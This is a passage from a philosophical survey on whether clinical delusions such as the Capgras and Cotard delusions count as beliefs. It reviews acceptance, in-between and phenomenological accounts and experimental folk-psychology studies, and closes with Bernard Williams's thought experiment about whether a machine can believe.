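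Daniel Dennett drew a similar line in the 1970s between beliefs and "opinions". A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl, but only a creature with language can have an opinion, which Dennett compared to a bet on the truth of a sentence. People's opinions can differ from their beliefs. Someone may hold the opinion that a horoscope is worthless, and say so when asked, while still planning the week around it.

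Some commitments at the second level are not beliefs. A lawyer may take her client's innocence as a premise in court without believing it. Frankish counts a commitment as a full belief only if it is unrestricted, meaning that the person is prepared to reason from the claim wherever it is relevant. Otherwise, it is a mere acceptance. Frankish (2014) suggests that delusions are acceptances of this kind, closely tied to language, and compares them to a scientist's attitude to a hypothesis and a politician's attitude to a policy.

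A delusion could then exist at the second level only. Applied to the man with the ice cream, the explanation goes as follows:

1. At the basic level, he has little or no confidence that anyone is waiting to kill him, and he would like an ice cream.
2. At the second level, he has committed himself to the premise that CIA agents have surrounded the hospital, so he asserts it and perhaps argues for it.
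3. Keeping a commitment takes motivation, and the motivation comes from the basic level. He will act on the premise only if he wants to keep to it more than he wants whatever it would cost him.
4. Staying indoors would cost him the ice cream, so he goes out.

Frankish says much the same about the Capgras delusion. If a man consistently acted on the premise that his wife is an impostor, he would leave home and fall out with the rest of the family. A man who wants to avoid this will use the premise only in settings where it does less damage.

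Frankish's account resembles Dutta's division between explicit and implicit beliefs, but Dutta could say only that the man's two kinds of belief conflict. Frankish adds that whether a patient acts on his delusion should depend on how much he has at stake in keeping the commitment or ignoring it. The account also allows for action after reflection, which Dutta had difficulty explaining. A patient who thinks carefully about the poison and eats anyway may care more about eating than about acting on the premise that his food is poisoned.

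Frankish's account needs to explain why anyone would commit himself to a premise like this. After a stroke, some people deny that their left side is paralysed, and it is easy to see why they would want to. Noordhof agrees that the account might suit such cases. But a man gains nothing obvious by accepting that he is dead or that his wife is gone. Frankish replies that we should look into the patient's motives. Noordhof regards this as only a promise of an explanation, and thinks the natural explanation for such a broad commitment is that the patient takes the claim to be true.

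Patients who do act on their delusions create a second difficulty. Suppose a man calls the police to report an impostor in his kitchen. If he merely accepts that there is an impostor, he calls because he is confident, usually without being aware of it, that acting on reasoning from this premise will turn out well, rather than because he takes the premise to be true. A lawyer who acts on a premise can explain what she is doing and why, but the patient cannot, and would be baffled by the suggestion that he is doing the same. His call is much easier to understand if he believes there is an impostor.

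Frankish's account also has some internal tension, because he defines accepting a claim as committing oneself to argue for it, reason with it and act on it. A patient who never acts on his delusion has therefore broken part of that commitment or never made that part. Frankish can reply that people often break commitments, but a doxasticist who compares delusions to resolutions about exercise can say the same. The reviewer of Frankish's book *Mind and Supermind* found the idea of premising interesting but doubted that adding a second level of mind achieved much.

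### Acceptance backed by a feeling

Dub (2014), in *Delusions as Acceptances*, explains differently why people accept such distressing claims. He describes delusions as pathological acceptances caused by pathological cognitive feelings. A cognitive feeling is one that seems to carry information, such as the feeling that a face is unfamiliar, and the person experiences it as a kind of internal evidence. A man with the Capgras delusion looks at his wife, has a powerful feeling that he does not know her, and accepts that she is someone else. The feeling returns every time he sees her, so he keeps accepting that claim.

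To explain why the patient then does so little, Dub suggests that these feelings exist to produce a temporary, simulated belief, or acceptance. Someone who suddenly feels that something is wrong may need to respond before working out what it would mean for his other beliefs. An acceptance lets him react to the alarm without revising them. Delusions would be alarms of this kind that never switch off, which would explain why a patient can maintain one for years while his beliefs about his marriage, his house and the time of dinner stay the same.

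The explanation works less well for delusions that spread. If acceptances bypass the general revision of beliefs, it is surprising that some people with the Capgras delusion go on to suspect the supposed impostor of plotting against them. Dub also uses the same mechanism, in which a feeling produces an acceptance, to explain phobias, and people with a fear of spiders act on their fear. If phobias work this way, classifying delusions as acceptances cannot by itself explain why they produce so little behaviour.

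Noordhof doubts that Dub's mechanism requires anything other than belief. People might form beliefs quickly, trusting their senses and feelings, and check them against everything else later. A faulty check would then leave a badly integrated belief. A feeling of unfamiliarity would also seem to support the true claim that the patient's wife feels like a stranger. Some further step takes him to the claim that she is a stranger, and that step is hard to describe without saying that he comes to think the claim is true.

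Dub thinks it is procrustean to explain all mental life with the few attitudes that philosophers already recognise, and could give that as an answer here. That is a good reason to look for other attitudes, but it does not show that delusions in particular need a new category. Dub also holds that patients who come to believe what they have accepted are no longer deluded. This is strange, because most people would say that a man who began by finding his wife unfamiliar, and ended by fully believing that she was an impostor, had become more deluded.

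### Neither believing nor failing to believe

The proposals so far all name a state that the patient is in. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, suggests that in some cases no such name may apply. He starts with an invented woman, Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. She acquired this "belief" by watching the sun set over the Pacific. She says that most pearls are black, would not recommend pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery, and would not be surprised by a purple one. Her "belief" only makes her flush on one side when she is on the telephone and say "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number. Schwitzgebel thinks Daiyu plainly does not believe that most pearls are white, because to be a belief, a state must have roughly the effects of a belief in the person who has it.

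We could line up a long series of people from Daiyu to you, each slightly more like an ordinary believer than the last. There is probably no sharp line in the series between those who don't believe that most pearls are white and those who do. "Believes" therefore seems to be vague, like "tall". If someone asks whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, the best answer is often his height. Schwitzgebel proposes that we treat some delusions in the same way, by describing what the person is disposed to do without saying simply that he believes the delusion or that he doesn't.

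Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1949 list of what a man does if he believes that the ice is dangerously thin. He tells himself and others that it is, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from the belief. He also skates warily, shudders, pictures possible disasters and warns other skaters. We can draw up a similar list for the belief that an impostor has replaced one's wife, and compare it with the case of the man who spoke gently to the supposed impostor but wanted to report his wife missing.

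| What a believer would tend to do | What the man did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Say that she is not his wife | Told her that his wife was missing | Yes |
| Draw conclusions from it | Concluded that the police ought to know | Yes |
| Try to find his wife | Went out once to look for her | Partly |
| Be wary of the impostor | Quizzed her about her past, but wanted her to come to the police station with him | Partly |
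| Feel alarm or anger | Spoke gently and seemed pleased to see her | No |
| Object when people say she is his wife | Unknown | Unknown |

He matches only part of the list, so he is a good candidate for an in-between case. A police officer deciding whether to expect a visit from him could reasonably say that he believes his wife is missing. A relative wondering whether the woman was safe alone with him might reasonably hesitate to say that he thinks she is a sinister stranger. Each answer would be incomplete. The man with the ice cream matches much less of the list. He made the claim, but he did not seem afraid or stay inside, so he may be closer to Daiyu's end of the series than to the middle.

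The scores depend on how we weigh the entries, and Schwitzgebel offers no formula. But he says that sincere assertion is only one of the ways a belief can guide someone, and not important enough to stand for the rest. Bortolotti gives assertion more weight. She also worries that in-between cases make it hard to say whether patients acted intentionally, which matters for questions of responsibility. Schwitzgebel replies that those questions should be hard if a patient's state of mind really is mixed.

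Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, takes a similar view and uses it to answer the common complaint that anyone who denies that delusions are beliefs must say what they are instead. Someone who fails to carry the tune of "Tea for Two" need not be singing some other song. Similarly, a patient may be believing something badly without being in some other, unidentified state. A therapist can still find it convenient to say that the patient believes it, as long as the listener will not expect the patient to behave like a full believer. Tumulty regards such a statement as useful shorthand, but not flatly true.

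For Tumulty, the difference between believing badly and not believing at all depends partly on whether people try to correct themselves when challenged. In *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, Tumulty uses figures from the study by Buchanan and colleagues, whose interviewers presented each patient with a possible contradiction to the delusion. Of the 23 patients who said they had acted on their delusion, 9 ignored the challenge, compared with 45 of the 56 who had not acted. Just one patient in either group defended the delusion by explaining the contradiction away, as we would expect a determined believer to do. A patient may ignore an interviewer for many reasons, including boredom. Still, the patients who had not acted were about twice as likely to ignore the challenge, which is a second way in which they were unlike believers.

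In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Andrew Moore and George Botterill (2023) reject the whole approach. They revive the objection that defeated the behaviourists, that beliefs have effects only in combination with other states of mind, and conclude that most beliefs have no typical effects to list. Socrates believed that there was hemlock in his cup and drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may go back to sleep, get the children up or run for a train. The belief that it is raining is a misleading example, because nearly everyone wants to stay dry. In Moore and Botterill's view, beliefs are quite unlike character traits such as shyness and greed, which have characteristic signs.

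Tumulty can reply that the entries on such a list are conditional. To believe there is chocolate cake in the kitchen is partly to be disposed to go there if one wants some. Moore and Botterill think a list covering every combination of desires and circumstances would be hopelessly long. That is a serious problem for the view that a belief is nothing more than the dispositions on the list, but a smaller one for using the list as evidence, provided we check what the person wants. The table above assumes that the man loves his wife and would be sorry to lose her. Tumulty mentions another man with the Capgras delusion who felt grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute, so his good cheer is little evidence either way about whether he believed she had gone.

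Moore and Botterill also deny that in-between cases count against representationalism, even though an internal representation seems to be something a person either has or lacks. Someone can store a belief and fail to retrieve it, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum said of the forgetful driver. People can also store conflicting representations, like a man who feels sure of God in church and argues against religion in seminars. Separate systems in the brain can also use different information. People with blindsight, who have damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, say they cannot see objects in part of their visual field but can walk around them.

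These explanations can be extended to delusions, where they lead to different predictions. If the man with the ice cream had a belief about the agents but failed to retrieve it, reminding him at the door should have made him turn back. If he also had a conflicting belief that the street was safe, the reminder might have started an argument but need not have stopped him. We cannot tell which to expect just by calling him an in-between case. Schwitzgebel accepts that representations can play the role of belief to a greater or lesser degree, so he and his critics agree that some cases have no yes-or-no answer. They disagree about whether anything is left to explain once we have described the person's dispositions. Psychologists who want to know why a patient does not act surely do have something further to explain.

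### A changed relation to reality

Psychiatrists in the phenomenological tradition, who study the structure of patients' experience, think these attempts at classification go wrong from the start. Karl Jaspers wrote that a true delusion involves "a transformation in our total awareness of reality". Louis Sass, and Parnas and colleagues, have developed this idea for schizophrenia. In their view, the patient has undergone a change in what it is for something to be real, rather than adding a strange belief to an otherwise ordinary stock.

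Parnas and colleagues support this by describing how such delusions begin. A 22-year-old man met old friends at an amusement park in Copenhagen and felt overwhelming happiness. On the way home, it suddenly came to him that he might be a saviour who would bring peace to the world. He had not inferred this from anything. According to the German psychiatrist Hemmo Müller-Suur, whom Parnas and colleagues follow, patients can be certain that something is happening before they have any idea what it is.

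To explain this certainty, Parnas and colleagues borrow from the French philosopher Michel Henry. If I dream that I am sitting by a fire, I am wrong about the fire but not about seeming to feel warm. They think that a psychotic experience begins at this level of how things seem, as a disturbance in the person's basic sense that his experiences are his own. Part of his inner life seems alien to him, and he is as certain of this as he would be of sadness or pain. He did not reach this certainty by drawing a conclusion about the world he shares with others, so evidence from that world cannot dislodge it.

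This also explains why stable patients so often fail to act on their delusions. If the man's conviction about the agents belongs to a different reality, it gives him no reason to avoid the kiosk in this one. He would have one only in an acute phase, when patients may confuse the two realities. Egan's account of bimaginings makes no comparable prediction.

Parnas and colleagues also describe a woman whose illness began with a feeling that someone had bugged her telephone. Years later, in remission and on medication, she told an interviewer that she no longer had strange ideas. When a supervisor asked why her telephone had been bugged, she answered that she still asked herself the same question. She had stopped reporting the delusion but had apparently never doubted it. Neither "she believes it" nor "she has given it up" seems to describe her state adequately.

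One problem with this account is that the man claimed there were agents outside the hospital, and he could be wrong about that, although he could not be wrong about how things seemed to him. Parnas and colleagues can say that his words describe an inner experience and are not really about the hospital. That reply is harder to give for the man who thought his tap water was toxic, since he acted on his delusion in the shared world. The account is also meant to cover only schizophrenia and related disorders, not delusional disorder or a case of the Capgras delusion that follows a brain injury in someone whose experience is otherwise normal.

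The phenomenological view may not be a form of anti-doxasticism. As López-Silva and colleagues point out, a delusion could involve a deep change in experience and still be a belief, because the patient might believe what the changed experience presents to him. Sass and Parnas would probably answer that calling this a belief drops most of what we normally use the word for. We ordinarily expect people to care whether their beliefs fit together and whether others share them, and many of these patients do not. *Delusions and Everyday Life* makes a related complaint about philosophers who study delusions by asking which attitude the person has. That question may be just as unsuited to fantasy and magical thinking, which are common in healthy people too.

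### Noordhof's dilemma

Noordhof thinks that existing anti-doxastic theories face a dilemma. Some appeal to familiar states, such as imagining and acceptance. We know how these states work, but they leave patients' behaviour as puzzling as it would be if patients believed their delusions. It is odd for a patient who believes his wife is missing not to look for her, but it is just as odd for him to call the police if he only imagines or accepts that she is missing. Other theories appeal to hybrid or in-between states, which fit patients' behaviour closely but are little help in predicting or explaining what they will do next.

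The dilemma summarises well what is wrong with Currie's view and Egan's. It is less damaging to Frankish, who can at least say that a patient's inaction should vary with what he would lose by keeping the commitment. It also misses part of Schwitzgebel's point. He can reply that calling a man five foot eleven describes his height without explaining it, and that a careful description is still better than a false one. Noordhof accepts that "half-believes" may accurately describe someone's state of mind. He doubts only that it explains the person's behaviour better than a belief plus an excuse.

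Noordhof suggests that anti-doxasticists stop looking for a single state behind every delusion, because their position is most convincing when it allows for variety. One patient may be engaged in an imaginative project that he takes extremely seriously, another may have an acceptance backed by a feeling, and a third may simply have a belief. This would mean giving up strong anti-doxasticism, which the clinical evidence already counts against. Noordhof also suggests that anyone who proposes a special delusional attitude should show that it helps explain what patients do, and doesn't just summarize their observed behavior.

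His most specific suggestion is a revision of Dub's theory. A patient might feel the conflict between his delusion and what he sees and what people he trusts tell him, and therefore not take the delusion to be true. But the feeling behind it is so strong that he cannot get rid of the thought or leave it out of his view of the world. He would then have a delusion without believing it, and his failure to act on it would need no excuse, since people do not usually act on claims they do not take to be true.

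There may be real patients like this. Parnas and colleagues quote a man who told Esquirol, "You are right, but you cannot convince me." The patient who said it was "as if" his girlfriend could read his thoughts may be another. The man with the ice cream fits less well, because he seemed untroubled, whereas Noordhof's patient would feel torn. Noordhof thinks doxasticists have the stronger case for now, because a belief with an excuse usually explains more than the alternatives. But that depends on finding an excuse, and nobody has found a convincing one for why the man walked out past his supposed assassins to buy an ice cream.

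## Strict and lenient notions of belief

Suppose psychologists spent a year following the man who bought the ice cream, recorded everything he said, did and felt, and worked out what he would have done in many other situations. Egan and Bortolotti could accept all their findings and still disagree about whether he believed that agents were waiting to kill him. Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, quotes Tim Bayne's observation that both sides agree that delusions work differently from ordinary beliefs. Doxasticists think the difference is too small to stop a delusion from being a belief, and their critics disagree. We cannot say who is right until we know how closely a state must resemble a typical belief to count as one.

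A strict notion of belief requires each belief to respond to evidence and guide action, whereas a lenient one allows individual beliefs to fail these requirements. The argument from action guidance needs the strict notion, because its first premise is false on the lenient one. But adopting the strict notion reveals nothing about the man, so a critic needs a reason to prefer it.

### Changing the word or keeping it

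Bortolotti and Miyazono describe a choice between revisionism and conservatism. Revisionists keep the word "belief" for states that respond to evidence and guide action, and want another name for states that resemble beliefs but do less of either. Conservatives use the word about as widely as people ordinarily do.

Revisionists can appeal to a view that, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is common among philosophers and psychologists: beliefs form a single category because of their role in producing intentional action. If that is right, a state that plays no such role has little in common with beliefs except that people report it in similar words.

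The drawback of a strict notion is that far fewer states would count as beliefs. Bortolotti and Miyazono object that revisionists protect an idealised notion that doesn't fit psychological research or our everyday experience of believers especially well. Revisionists also need names for everything they exclude. The philosopher J. Robert Thompson argues that the reasons for adding one new belief-like state are equally good reasons for adding many others. Porcher makes a similar objection to Egan's bimaginings. If each mixture of effects requires its own attitude, the Capgras and Cotard delusions might each need one, and it is hard to see what we would learn from the names.

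Conservatives avoid this, but they also need a threshold for what counts as a belief. Bortolotti and Miyazono say that the category cannot include states with no effect on behaviour or no sensitivity to evidence at all, but they do not say how much of either is enough. The man with the ice cream did make his accusation, so his delusion had some effect on his behaviour, and a conservative has to decide whether one accusation is enough for it to count as a belief.

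### Religion and superstition

Anyone who applies the strict notion to delusions has to apply it to other convictions too, or face Bortolotti's charge of a double standard. Religious and superstitious convictions often resist evidence, and many people act on them only occasionally. Noordhof says that Van Leeuwen and Anna Ichino therefore deny that such convictions are beliefs. On Van Leeuwen's account, a conviction that guides what someone does in church but has no influence at work is not a belief, however sincerely the person professes it.

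The words people choose provide some evidence for this kind of distinction. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, in *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, cite research in which English speakers tended to say that someone "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine but "thinks" that the wine is a merlot. Speakers of Fante and Chinese make a similar distinction. Neil Levy replies that speakers choose the word based on what the attitude is about, not on what kind of attitude it is.

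Vesga and colleagues tested this with four pairs of short stories, keeping the claim the same within each pair. Each of 383 American adults read one story. In one pair, Adam maintains that his friend John did not steal from an aid organisation. In one version, Adam wants to accept whatever is true and would change his mind if he saw strong evidence. In the other, he wants to be loyal and would resist such evidence. Participants then chose "thinks" or "believes" to complete a sentence about him. Across the four pairs, the odds of choosing "believes" were about 2.4 times as high when the person held the claim for reasons such as loyalty or faith. The difference remained after allowing for how certain the person seemed.

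Levy's explanation does not cover this result, because the claim about John was the same in both versions. But the result is also awkward for revisionists who would reserve "belief" for states that track evidence. It suggests that people distinguish two kinds of conviction, as Van Leeuwen says, but that English speakers prefer the word "believes" for the kind these revisionists would exclude.

Noordhof objects instead that when we talk about beliefs, we seem to be interested in the most general kind of state about the world on which people act. A person who refuses to fly on Friday the thirteenth acts on a view about the world, however badly supported. Refusing to call that view a belief gives up some of this generality, and Noordhof thinks revisionists need to justify doing so. The objection works well against excluding convictions because they resist evidence, but less well against excluding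 convictions that people profess and hardly ever act on.

### Dogs and babies

Donald Davidson's conditions for belief exclude many more states than Van Leeuwen's do. Davidson was an interpretationist who thought that we can make sense of people only if they are largely rational. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he also argued that creatures without language have no beliefs at all:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it can be surprised to find that it was wrong.
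2. To be surprised in this way, it must recognise that it believed something false, so it needs the concept of a belief.
3. A creature can acquire that concept, and with it the contrast between what it believes and what is so, only by communicating in language.
4. So creatures without language have no beliefs.

Davidson discussed an example in which a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up an oak tree, while the cat sits in a nearby maple. Most of us would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. On Davidson's view, the dog does not think this, and a baby who looks for a toy under the wrong cushion does not think the toy is there.

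Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the conditions. The second step seems to be the weak point. A dog that runs to its bowl and finds it empty can register that things are not as it expected, and start sniffing around the kitchen, without thinking about its own beliefs. The dog at the oak is also a model case for anyone who connects belief with action, because it wants the cat and barks where it takes the cat to be.

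Davidson allowed that we might have no better way to explain the dog's behaviour than to attribute beliefs to it. He compared this to explaining the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. He thought that an attribution could be useful without being true. This is fair, but it does not show that the dog is more like the missile than like us.

A philosopher who requires both speech and action for belief will deny beliefs to the dog, which acts on how it takes things to be but cannot say so, and to the man who accuses the nurses, since he says that his food is poisoned but does not act accordingly. Porcher mentions an answer that the philosopher Stephen Stich borrowed from his young son when asked whether animals have beliefs: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Bayne suggests saying much the same about delusions.

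### How little a believer can do

Philosophers who want to keep the connection between belief and rationality, but find Davidson's standard too demanding, often turn to Christopher Cherniak. In 1986 Cherniak proposed that someone with a given set of beliefs and desires would undertake "some, but not necessarily all, of those actions that are apparently appropriate". On this view, hypocrites, forgetful people and most others can hold beliefs that they sometimes fail to act on.

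The man with the ice cream easily meets Cherniak's condition. He wanted an ice cream, believed that the kiosk sold them, and bought one there. But the condition applies to a person's beliefs and desires as a set, so meeting it shows that the man has beliefs, but not whether the thought about the agents is one of them.

Bortolotti's conditions apply more closely to individual beliefs. On Noordhof's summary, a belief must have some inferential connections to the person's other states, show some sensitivity to evidence and have some manifestation in behaviour. The person must also be able to report it and defend it with reasons to some extent. Noordhof objects that these conditions underdescribe belief, because we cannot tell from them when it is legitimate to attribute a belief or what to expect of someone who has one. He adds that interpretationists are badly placed to say more. They hold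 that belief is nothing beyond what an interpreter's rules of attribution pick out, so if those rules are vague, no further fact can settle whether someone has a belief.

Bortolotti could answer that a vague word needs vague conditions. But a doxasticist wants to say that the man with the ice cream definitely believes in the agents, and conditions this loose do not support a definite answer. They apply at least as well to Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, in which a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to believe it.

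Noordhof considers combining a modest rationality requirement for all believers with separate psychological accounts of humans, other higher mammals and robots. He prefers to drop the separate accounts and make the modest requirement part of the functional role of belief. We could then say what a belief typically does and list the circumstances that excuse it from doing so. This gives a definite account of belief, but we would again have to find a circumstance that excuses the trip to the kiosk.

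### Believing whatever one considers

The most lenient notion comes from the Spinozan theory, which holds that merely considering a claim means believing it. Rejecting the claim is a separate, later step that takes effort.

Bongiorno describes the experiment that made the theory popular. In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. On some trials people also had to respond to a tone, which made it harder to take in the signal. The interruptions made people worse at remembering that false definitions were false, but not at remembering that true ones were true. We would expect this if believing is automatic and rejecting takes effort. However, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder ran similar experiments in 2019 and got very different results.

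Bongiorno points out that the theory would make every delusion a belief, though he does not argue that the theory is true. On this theory, even if Currie is right that the man with the ice cream imagines the agents, the man has to represent the claim to imagine it, so he also believes it.

To judge whether such fleeting states count as beliefs, Bongiorno borrows four minimal conditions from Eric Mandelbaum. The state must be true or false, people must be able to acquire it through perception, it must be able to combine with desires to cause behaviour, and it must be available as a premise in reasoning. In a later experiment by Gilbert's team, people read crime reports in which coloured print marked some statements as false, and then recommended prison terms. Those who had to search for digits while reading recommended terms about twice as long when the false statements made the crime look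 worse as when they made it look milder. They had evidently reasoned from statements marked as false.

On this view, a belief only has to be capable of causing action. Bongiorno supposes, like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which would explain why a belief may not cause action. The man could have stored his belief in the agents in one fragment and his belief that the street was safe in another, with only the second fragment active when he went out.

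That may explain his behaviour well, but it does not solve the problem of the daydreamer, who on this theory also comes to believe in the agents. A critic can grant that the man believes in them in the Spinozan sense and then revive the original dispute by asking whether he believes in them in whatever further sense separates him from the daydreamer.

### Words against conduct

Conservatives make the testable claim that ordinary usage supports their view. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014) ran five online experiments with American adults. Participants read about Don, who recovers from a brain injury but tells people that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine.

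In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants read that Don went on eating, sleeping and going to the movies with Katherine, and the other half read that he now refused to. The researchers asked some participants whether Don believed that she was an impostor, and others whether he thought so "at least on some level". In every group, between 90 and 100 per cent said yes, and Don's conduct made no detectable difference.

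In the second experiment, 202 people read that Don lived with Katherine as before. The researchers varied whether he called her an impostor once or every day, and each participant rated one statement about him from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Don said it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| He believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| He thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
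| He believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| He thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

When Don said only once that Katherine was an impostor, people judged by his conduct and denied that he believed it, but when he said it daily, they attributed the belief to him despite his conduct. The figures 0.19 and −0.35 do not differ reliably from zero, so people were undecided on those questions. But they agreed that the Don who repeats his claim daily thinks both that Katherine is an impostor and that she is his wife. In a third experiment, with 55 people, the same individuals gave both answers.

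Participants might have said "believes" only because they had no better option. The fourth experiment therefore let 137 people choose between belief and imagination. Ninety per cent preferred "at least on some level thinks" to "is just imagining", but only 63 per cent preferred "actually believes" to "just imagines". More than a third of the second group therefore agreed with Currie that this was imagination. In the last experiment, with 120 people, a man tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy. People attributed the belief more readily when he said it every day. This was true whether he had a psychiatric disorder or just a passion for mystery novels, and people took about as long to answer in both cases.

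In a much larger follow-up, *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues found an effect of conduct that the first experiment had not detected. They gave Don's story to 5,788 people in 22 countries and analysed the answers of the 5,554 who had understood it. 91 per cent said Don believed Katherine was an impostor when he avoided her, and 80 per cent said so when he lived with her as before. Participants in Iran and in a student sample from Guangzhou, China, were almost evenly divided when his words and conduct conflicted.

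Rose and colleagues suggest that people everywhere consider sincere assertions first and look at conduct only if there are none or if they doubt the speaker's sincerity. If everyone followed that rule, Don's conduct should have made no difference, but it did in 16 of the 26 samples. The researchers accept that a minority may not follow it. Some participants may also have taken Don's behaviour as a sign that he was not sincere. The researchers asked about this only informally, questioning 25 English speakers and some colleagues abroad.

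These results are strong evidence against the claim that people ordinarily refuse to attribute a belief that does not guide action. They are less informative about the hardest cases. Living with a woman one calls an impostor is strange but not obviously dangerous, and none of the stories involved someone who eats food he calls poisoned or strolls past people he calls assassins. As the 2014 paper makes clear, a philosopher may also want to improve on the ordinary concept. Ordinary usage supports conservatism as an account of what "belief" means now, but it does not show that the conservative notion is the best one for a theory of the mind.

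### Thin and thick belief

People are willing to say that Don "thinks" Katherine is his wife, but not that he "believes" it. This fits a distinction that the same three philosophers had already proposed in *Belief through thick and thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2013). On their account, a thin belief consists in representing a claim as true and storing it as information. A thick belief also involves some emotion or commitment, such as being glad that the claim is true, endorsing it, avowing it or promoting an agenda that makes sense given it.

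Buckwalter and colleagues give the example of Stewart, whose parents taught him that the earth is at the centre of the universe. In his physics exam he writes that the earth revolves around the sun and explains the evidence perfectly, but he still accepts what his parents told him. When the researchers tested a similar case, only 11 per cent of participants said that the student, Karen, believed that the earth revolves around the sun, but 66 per cent said that she thought so on some level. Only 28 per cent attributed this thin kind of belief to Sloan, who had skipped every class and guessed the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers also suggest that it sounds less odd to say that a computer "on some level thinks" something than that it "believes" it.

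Don's case suggests that a belief can be thick without guiding action. His view that Katherine is his wife guides nearly everything he does, yet people say that he "thinks" it. They save "believes" for the claim that he announces every day and otherwise ignores. Since avowing a claim is one way to thicken a belief, a delusion can be a thick belief even if it leads only to talk. The distinction between thick and thin belief seems to capture how much of a stand someone takes on a claim, which need not match how much they act on it.

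### Whether the dispute is only verbal

Porcher thinks the dispute about whether delusions are beliefs is much like one between botanists, who count a cucumber as a fruit, and cooks, who do not, though neither group is mistaken about cucumbers. Porcher gives two tests for whether a dispute is of this kind. The first, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is to distinguish two senses of the disputed word and see whether the disagreement disappears. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* tries to do this for another dispute, about whether people who judge an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. Roughly, a thick moral belief brings motivation with it and a thin one need not, so both sides can be right. The second test, from Dub, is to ban the word and see whether the two sides can still state their disagreement.

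If we stop using the word "belief", much of the argument from action guidance disappears. The claim that beliefs by their nature guide action becomes a decision about how to use a word. The disagreement between Bortolotti, who gives assertion a good deal of weight, and Schwitzgebel, who gives it less, also looks largely verbal, at least where they agree about what a patient with delusions is disposed to do.

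Other disagreements remain under the ban. Currie holds that the man produced the thought about the agents himself and failed to notice that he had. Frankish expects a patient to act on a delusion less as the consequences of doing so get worse. Miyazono's account requires that the mechanisms behind the delusion be the ones that normally let people keep track of the world. Each of these claims could be false, whatever we call the man's state. Porcher is therefore right about the question "Are delusions beliefs?" when all the facts are known, but too quick to dismiss the theories proposed to answer it.

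Porcher concludes that folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, does not determine whether many delusions are beliefs. On this view, researchers should describe the processes that produce delusions, from brain chemistry to the patient's experience, and leave the word "belief" to settings such as therapy and the courts, where people cannot do without it.

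One of Porcher's own cases suggests that the word is more useful than this. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who had the Cotard delusion, woke her husband before sunrise, crying with joy, to tell him that they and their dog were all dead. She thought she was in an afterlife, where she had a second chance to be compassionate. She became kinder, even to telemarketers. We understand her kindness because we know what she took to be true and what she wanted. A description of her brain might explain why she thought she was dead, but it would not replace this explanation of her kindness.

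### Letting the purpose decide

If the facts don't settle what counts as a belief, we could choose a notion of belief based on what we want it for. Bortolotti and Miyazono point out that attributing a delusion often serves the same purposes as attributing a belief, since it helps people predict and understand one another and cooperate. Bortolotti (2024), in *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, takes a similar approach to the word "delusional". In her view, we call a belief delusional when it seems central to the speaker's identity but strikes us as implausible and unshakeable. This usage covers conspiracy theories as well as clinical delusions, and she accepts that such a broad label will help for some purposes and not for others.

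Different purposes favour different notions of belief. A nurse who has to predict whether the man with the ice cream will leave the building needs a strict notion, because anyone told that he believes in the assassins will expect him to stay inside. A therapist may do better with a lenient one, because the therapist needs to know what the man is likely to claim next week, what seems to him to support it, and what he might do if his illness became acute. If he had attacked a passer-by whom he took for an agent, a court would want to know whether the delusion motivated him at that moment, and his calm trips to the kiosk on other days would matter only as evidence about that.

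Davidson's missile shows that a useful attribution can be false. But the purpose of an attribution can determine what we mean by "believes" without making the attribution true. The facts about the man can then determine whether he believes in the agents. If the nurse means that he will avoid the street, he does not believe in them in that sense. If the therapist means only that he will sincerely make the same claim tomorrow, the attribution may well be true.

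## What counts as action in an artificial system

The man in hospital accused the nurses and then ate his dinner, and philosophers disagree only about what this implies. But it can be unclear whether an artificial system has done anything at all. When a chatbot outputs a sentence, we have to decide whether this is more like a person speaking or a thermometer giving a reading.

### A machine that cannot lie

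Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self* (1973), discussed a machine of this kind long before language models existed. In the essay "Deciding to Believe", Williams lists five features of belief:

1. Beliefs aim at truth, so we can assess them as true or false.
2. The simplest way to express a belief is to assert it.
3. People can believe something without asserting it, and assert it without believing it.
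4. Beliefs can rest on evidence.
5. Together with a person's projects, beliefs explain what the person does.

Williams's machine prints out sentences. It has sensors, stores what they register and draws something like inferences from it. It also distinguishes the claims it puts forward from those it merely supposes for the sake of argument. So it more or less has the first, second and fourth features. But Williams calls its states B-states, which he considers poorer than beliefs, because the machine lacks the third feature. Its internal state leads directly to its print-out, so if it registers that a flight leaves at noon but prints "one o'clock", it has broken down rather than tried to mislead anyone.

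Williams requires the ability to decide whether to say what one believes, say something else or keep quiet for full belief, so the action that matters most on this account is speech, rather than fetching beer or refusing food. Williams still accepts that the machine knows when the flight leaves, because we often call someone knowledgeable just for being a reliable source. For example, if a woman having an affair tells her lover "He knows", it would be absurd for the lover to ask whether the man has good reasons for what he thinks.

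The requirement seems too strict if it means that believers must be able to lie. A toddler who has not yet learned to lie can surely believe there is milk in a cup. But a toddler can at least refuse to answer, which Williams's machine cannot do.

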